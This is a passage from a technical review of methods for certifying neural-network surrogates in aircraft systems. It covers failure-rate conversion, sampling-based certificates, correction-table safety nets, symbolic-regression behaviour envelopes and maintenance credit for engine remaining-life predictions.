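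These limits are far above the usual rates for aircraft hardware. Dalla Corte presents them as constraints on the learned component, for use alongside monitoring, fallback functions and human oversight. Agogino and colleagues warn that a model's performance metrics are hard to relate to safety objectives.

To get from a rate p per output to a rate per flight hour, one has to know how many outputs the model gives in an hour, N, and how many bad ones it takes to cause a failure. Dalla Corte gives formulas for several cases:

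- one bad output is enough: 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ
- it takes k bad outputs in a row: (N/k) · pᵏ

With p = 1% and five outputs a second, N = 18,000 outputs an hour. If one bad output is enough to cause a failure, a failure in any given hour is practically certain. If it takes 15 bad outputs in a row, which is three seconds' worth, the formula gives about 1.2 × 10⁻²⁷ per hour.

The second figure is meaningless for most real systems because both formulas assume that errors are independent. The runway network reads the last 12 seconds of flight data, which is 60 readings. If it runs at every new reading, consecutive inputs share 59 readings, so an error is likely to persist. If all errors came in three-second blocks, a 1% error rate would mean 36 seconds of bad output per hour, or 12 failures. The same test result could therefore mean 12 failures an hour or practically none, depending on how errors cluster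 in time. Dalla Corte calls the assumptions strong and leaves the conversion to future work.

Calculating a usable rate therefore requires the distribution of inputs in service, the duration and correlation of errors, and an analysis of how the rest of the system handles a bad output. This calculation is still necessary when a proof removes one cause of failure from it.

### The case for statistical evidence

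*Bounding the Black Box* argues that regulators should rely on statistical certificates instead of proofs. An authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and a range of perturbations, and the developer would then show by sampling that the model's failure probability within that range is acceptable. The paper's two main objections to formal verification are that it becomes intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons and that it needs access to the weights, which commercial suppliers often keep secret.

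The proposed method, RoMA, runs a classifier on many randomly perturbed copies of an input and records the highest score that any wrong label receives each time. If these scores are normally distributed, or become so after a standard transformation, the fitted distribution gives the probability that a wrong label's score crosses a chosen threshold. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds an error margin. For a regression model, one could use the change in output instead of the score.

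On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours and did not finish within 24 hours on slightly larger problems. Sampling also has the advantage that the number of samples needed to estimate a failure rate does not depend on the network's size or number of inputs.

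The scaling objection is weak for the surrogates discussed here. Airbus's stress network has 330 hidden units, and in the 2026 verification competition α,β-CROWN settled properties of a classifier with 138 million parameters. The objection is stronger when a proof must cover a whole operating domain with many inputs. Secret weights are an obstacle for an outside assessor, but a company seeking approval for its own surrogate has them.

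Supporters of proof reply that sampling cannot exclude rare failures. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues that no finite test set can certify correctness across a large input space. *Bounding the Black Box* concedes much of this, warning that if the samples miss a narrow but catastrophic region, the method can end up "falsely certifying an unsafe system".

The problem is worst at very low failure rates, such as the paper's certification target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for an automatic car braking system. This example is a proof of concept without measured results, and it compares the hourly target with a failure probability per input, which is a different quantity. Showing with 99% confidence that the rate per input is below 10⁻⁹ takes about 4.6 billion independent samples with no failures. Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper uses, would require about 2 × 10¹⁸.

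RoMA can reach such low figures with fewer samples only by extending the fitted normal curve about six standard deviations from its centre, where there are no data to check it. As with the confidence intervals in randomized smoothing, the sample may miss a rare jump in the output, and the sampled outputs may still fit a normal curve perfectly. Agreement to within 1% on ACAS Xu gives little reassurance, because one percentage point is ten million times the target.

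*Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Airbus and the Technical University of Madrid, makes a more modest case for statistics. It observes that nobody has clearly defined what would count as a certifiable validation protocol for an industrial surrogate, and it proposes one with ten steps and feedback loops between them. In its main example, a surrogate predicts six reserve factors from 26 loads and other features. Reserve factors rate how far a fuselage panel is from failing in ways such as buckling.

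Much of this supports claims that a stability proof cannot support. For instance, Lacasa and colleagues spread their simulation runs evenly over the input space, and they calculate the input scaling from the training data alone so that no information leaks from the test data. They also acknowledge that the data needed to cover the input space grows exponentially with the number of features. Statistical methods therefore have the same scaling problem as proofs over a grid of cells when the claim is about coverage rather than an average rate.

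For a small surrogate whose weights are available, there is little reason not to use both proof and sampling. A proof is better for supporting the stability claim, and sampling is better for estimating accuracy and the frequency of failures in service. If only sampling is possible, a claim of one failure in 1,000 is realistic, but a claim of one in a billion usually depends on assumptions that nobody can test.

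### Safety nets: storing the network's mistakes

If the number of possible inputs is limited, engineers can check the network's output for every one and store the correct answer in a table wherever the network is wrong. In service, the software looks in the table first and uses the network only if the input is not there. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from DLR, tests this idea on two simplified collision-avoidance systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents.

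| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points, all networks | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system gives the right advice at every grid point by construction, however inaccurate the network is. A less accurate network only makes the table larger. On a workstation, the combined system answers in less than a tenth of a millisecond, well within the one second between the collision-avoidance system's updates.

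The guarantee holds only at the grid points. The software moves each real input to the nearest grid point, whereas the original lookup tables interpolate between points. In VCAS, 65 values cover a range of 16,000 feet in relative altitude, so neighbouring values are 250 feet apart on average. An earlier version, by other researchers, divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network agreed with the original table throughout each box. Boxes without a proof went into the correction table, so that version's guarantee also covers the values between grid points.

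DLR reports memory savings of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and more than one for VCAS, but it compares them with the full ACAS X tables, which need 4 GiB or more and cover a much larger problem. Because the safety net returns only the advice at the nearest grid point, a plain table with one byte per point could return the same advice in about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets need. DLR estimates that better encoding would shrink the VCAS system to about 20 MiB, which would make the network worthwhile because it would then need less memory than the plain table.

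The method could suit a braking-distance surrogate with a few inputs. Engineers would store the reference distance wherever the network's error is too large, and use proofs to cover the space between grid points. It would not suit a stress model with 216 loads, because the grid would be far too large.

### Behaviour envelopes: proving that a formula makes physical sense

*Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Certification Using Symbolic Regression* (Neumaier, Anselment and Rudolph, 2025) replaces the network with a short formula. Symbolic regression searches combinations of simple functions for one that fits the data. Experts separately write a *behaviour envelope*, a list of conditions that any physically sensible answer must meet, and then prove that the formula meets them both at and between the data points.

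Their example predicts how fast a Mini-Nimbus sailplane sinks, in metres per second, from its airspeed v in kilometres per hour. With rounded numbers, the formula is

sink rate = 1.032 / (cos(u) + 0.732), where u = (190/v)^1.282 − 2.913.

The envelope has eight conditions, including continuity, a single minimum and a best glide ratio (distance flown per unit of height lost) between 25 and 70. Most have short proofs. The formula could only jump where cos(u) = −0.732, which requires |u| to be at least about 2.39. Over the permitted range of 67.5 to 190 km/h, u stays between −1.91 and 0.86, so the curve is continuous. The sink rate is lowest where cos(u) = 1, at about 82.6 km/h. The best glide ratio is 41.5, and the largest error at the data points is 1.7% of the average sink rate.

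One of the proofs has a gap. The paper argues that the curve never changes from bending upwards to bending downwards because v appears only once in the formula and the curve has only one minimum, but a curve with one minimum can still change in this way. The conclusion is probably right, since the slope, calculated at ten speeds across the range, increases from each speed to the next, but a computer-checked proof would have exposed the missing step.

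An envelope this wide rules out absurd answers but not moderately wrong ones. A formula with a best glide ratio of 60 would also satisfy that condition, so accuracy still depends on the data, and Neumaier, Anselment and Rudolph used the same few points for fitting and testing. They prefer formulas because verifying networks is hard in general, but the network they compare has one input and three hidden units, so it is easy to verify. The conditions are just as useful for networks, since many are range and monotonicity rules, which verifiers already handle. They leave larger systems to future work.

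### Approved products and maintenance credit

No approved product in the published aviation cases relied on a robustness certificate for a learned regression model. The closest approval case is Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude function, but its published list of evidence contains no formal proof. EASA and Collins demonstrated proofs on the bearing-life network but did not put it through an approval. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, by Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues from Imperial College London and Boeing, also reports research rather than an approval. It used the Venus verifier on two Boeing networks to find either proof of safe operation or counterexamples. Approval files are often confidential, so an unpublished case may exist.

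The authorities would already be familiar with proofs. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* notes that industry uses formal methods to certify conventional critical software.

Predictions of remaining life may offer an easier first use, because they can run on the ground and affect maintenance rather than flight. An operator needs *maintenance credit* to replace or postpone a scheduled task based on these predictions. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The credit comes through an analysis of aircraft health monitoring within MSG-3, the industry's method for deciding which scheduled tasks an aircraft needs. The authority that oversees the operator validates the ground-based algorithm for effectiveness and reliability, and the credit covers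 only tasks that do not affect safety. Standards for assuring the prediction software are still in preparation.

A stability certificate could support the reliability part of that validation, for example by proving that sensor noise cannot lengthen a predicted life by more than 20 flights. The operator has to show effectiveness separately, by demonstrating that the model detects real wear early enough.

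Henry and colleagues' model predicts the remaining life of a jet engine from 13 sensor averages using 411 if-then rules. Its structure should allow proofs of properties such as "if the estimated damage is complete, the predicted life is zero", but they did not run a solver. They consider such proofs out of reach for networks of a million parameters, though the 2026 competition results do not support that distinction. Proving this property would not show that the model's predictions are accurate in general. Its typical error across all types of fault was 11.5 flights.

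The model's error rose to 19.6 flights on engines with only a fan fault when such engines were left out of training. The sensor averages contain little information about fan wear, so the estimated damage rose only partway to complete and the predicted life stayed too high. The property about complete damage would still hold for these engines, because the model never estimates their damage as complete.
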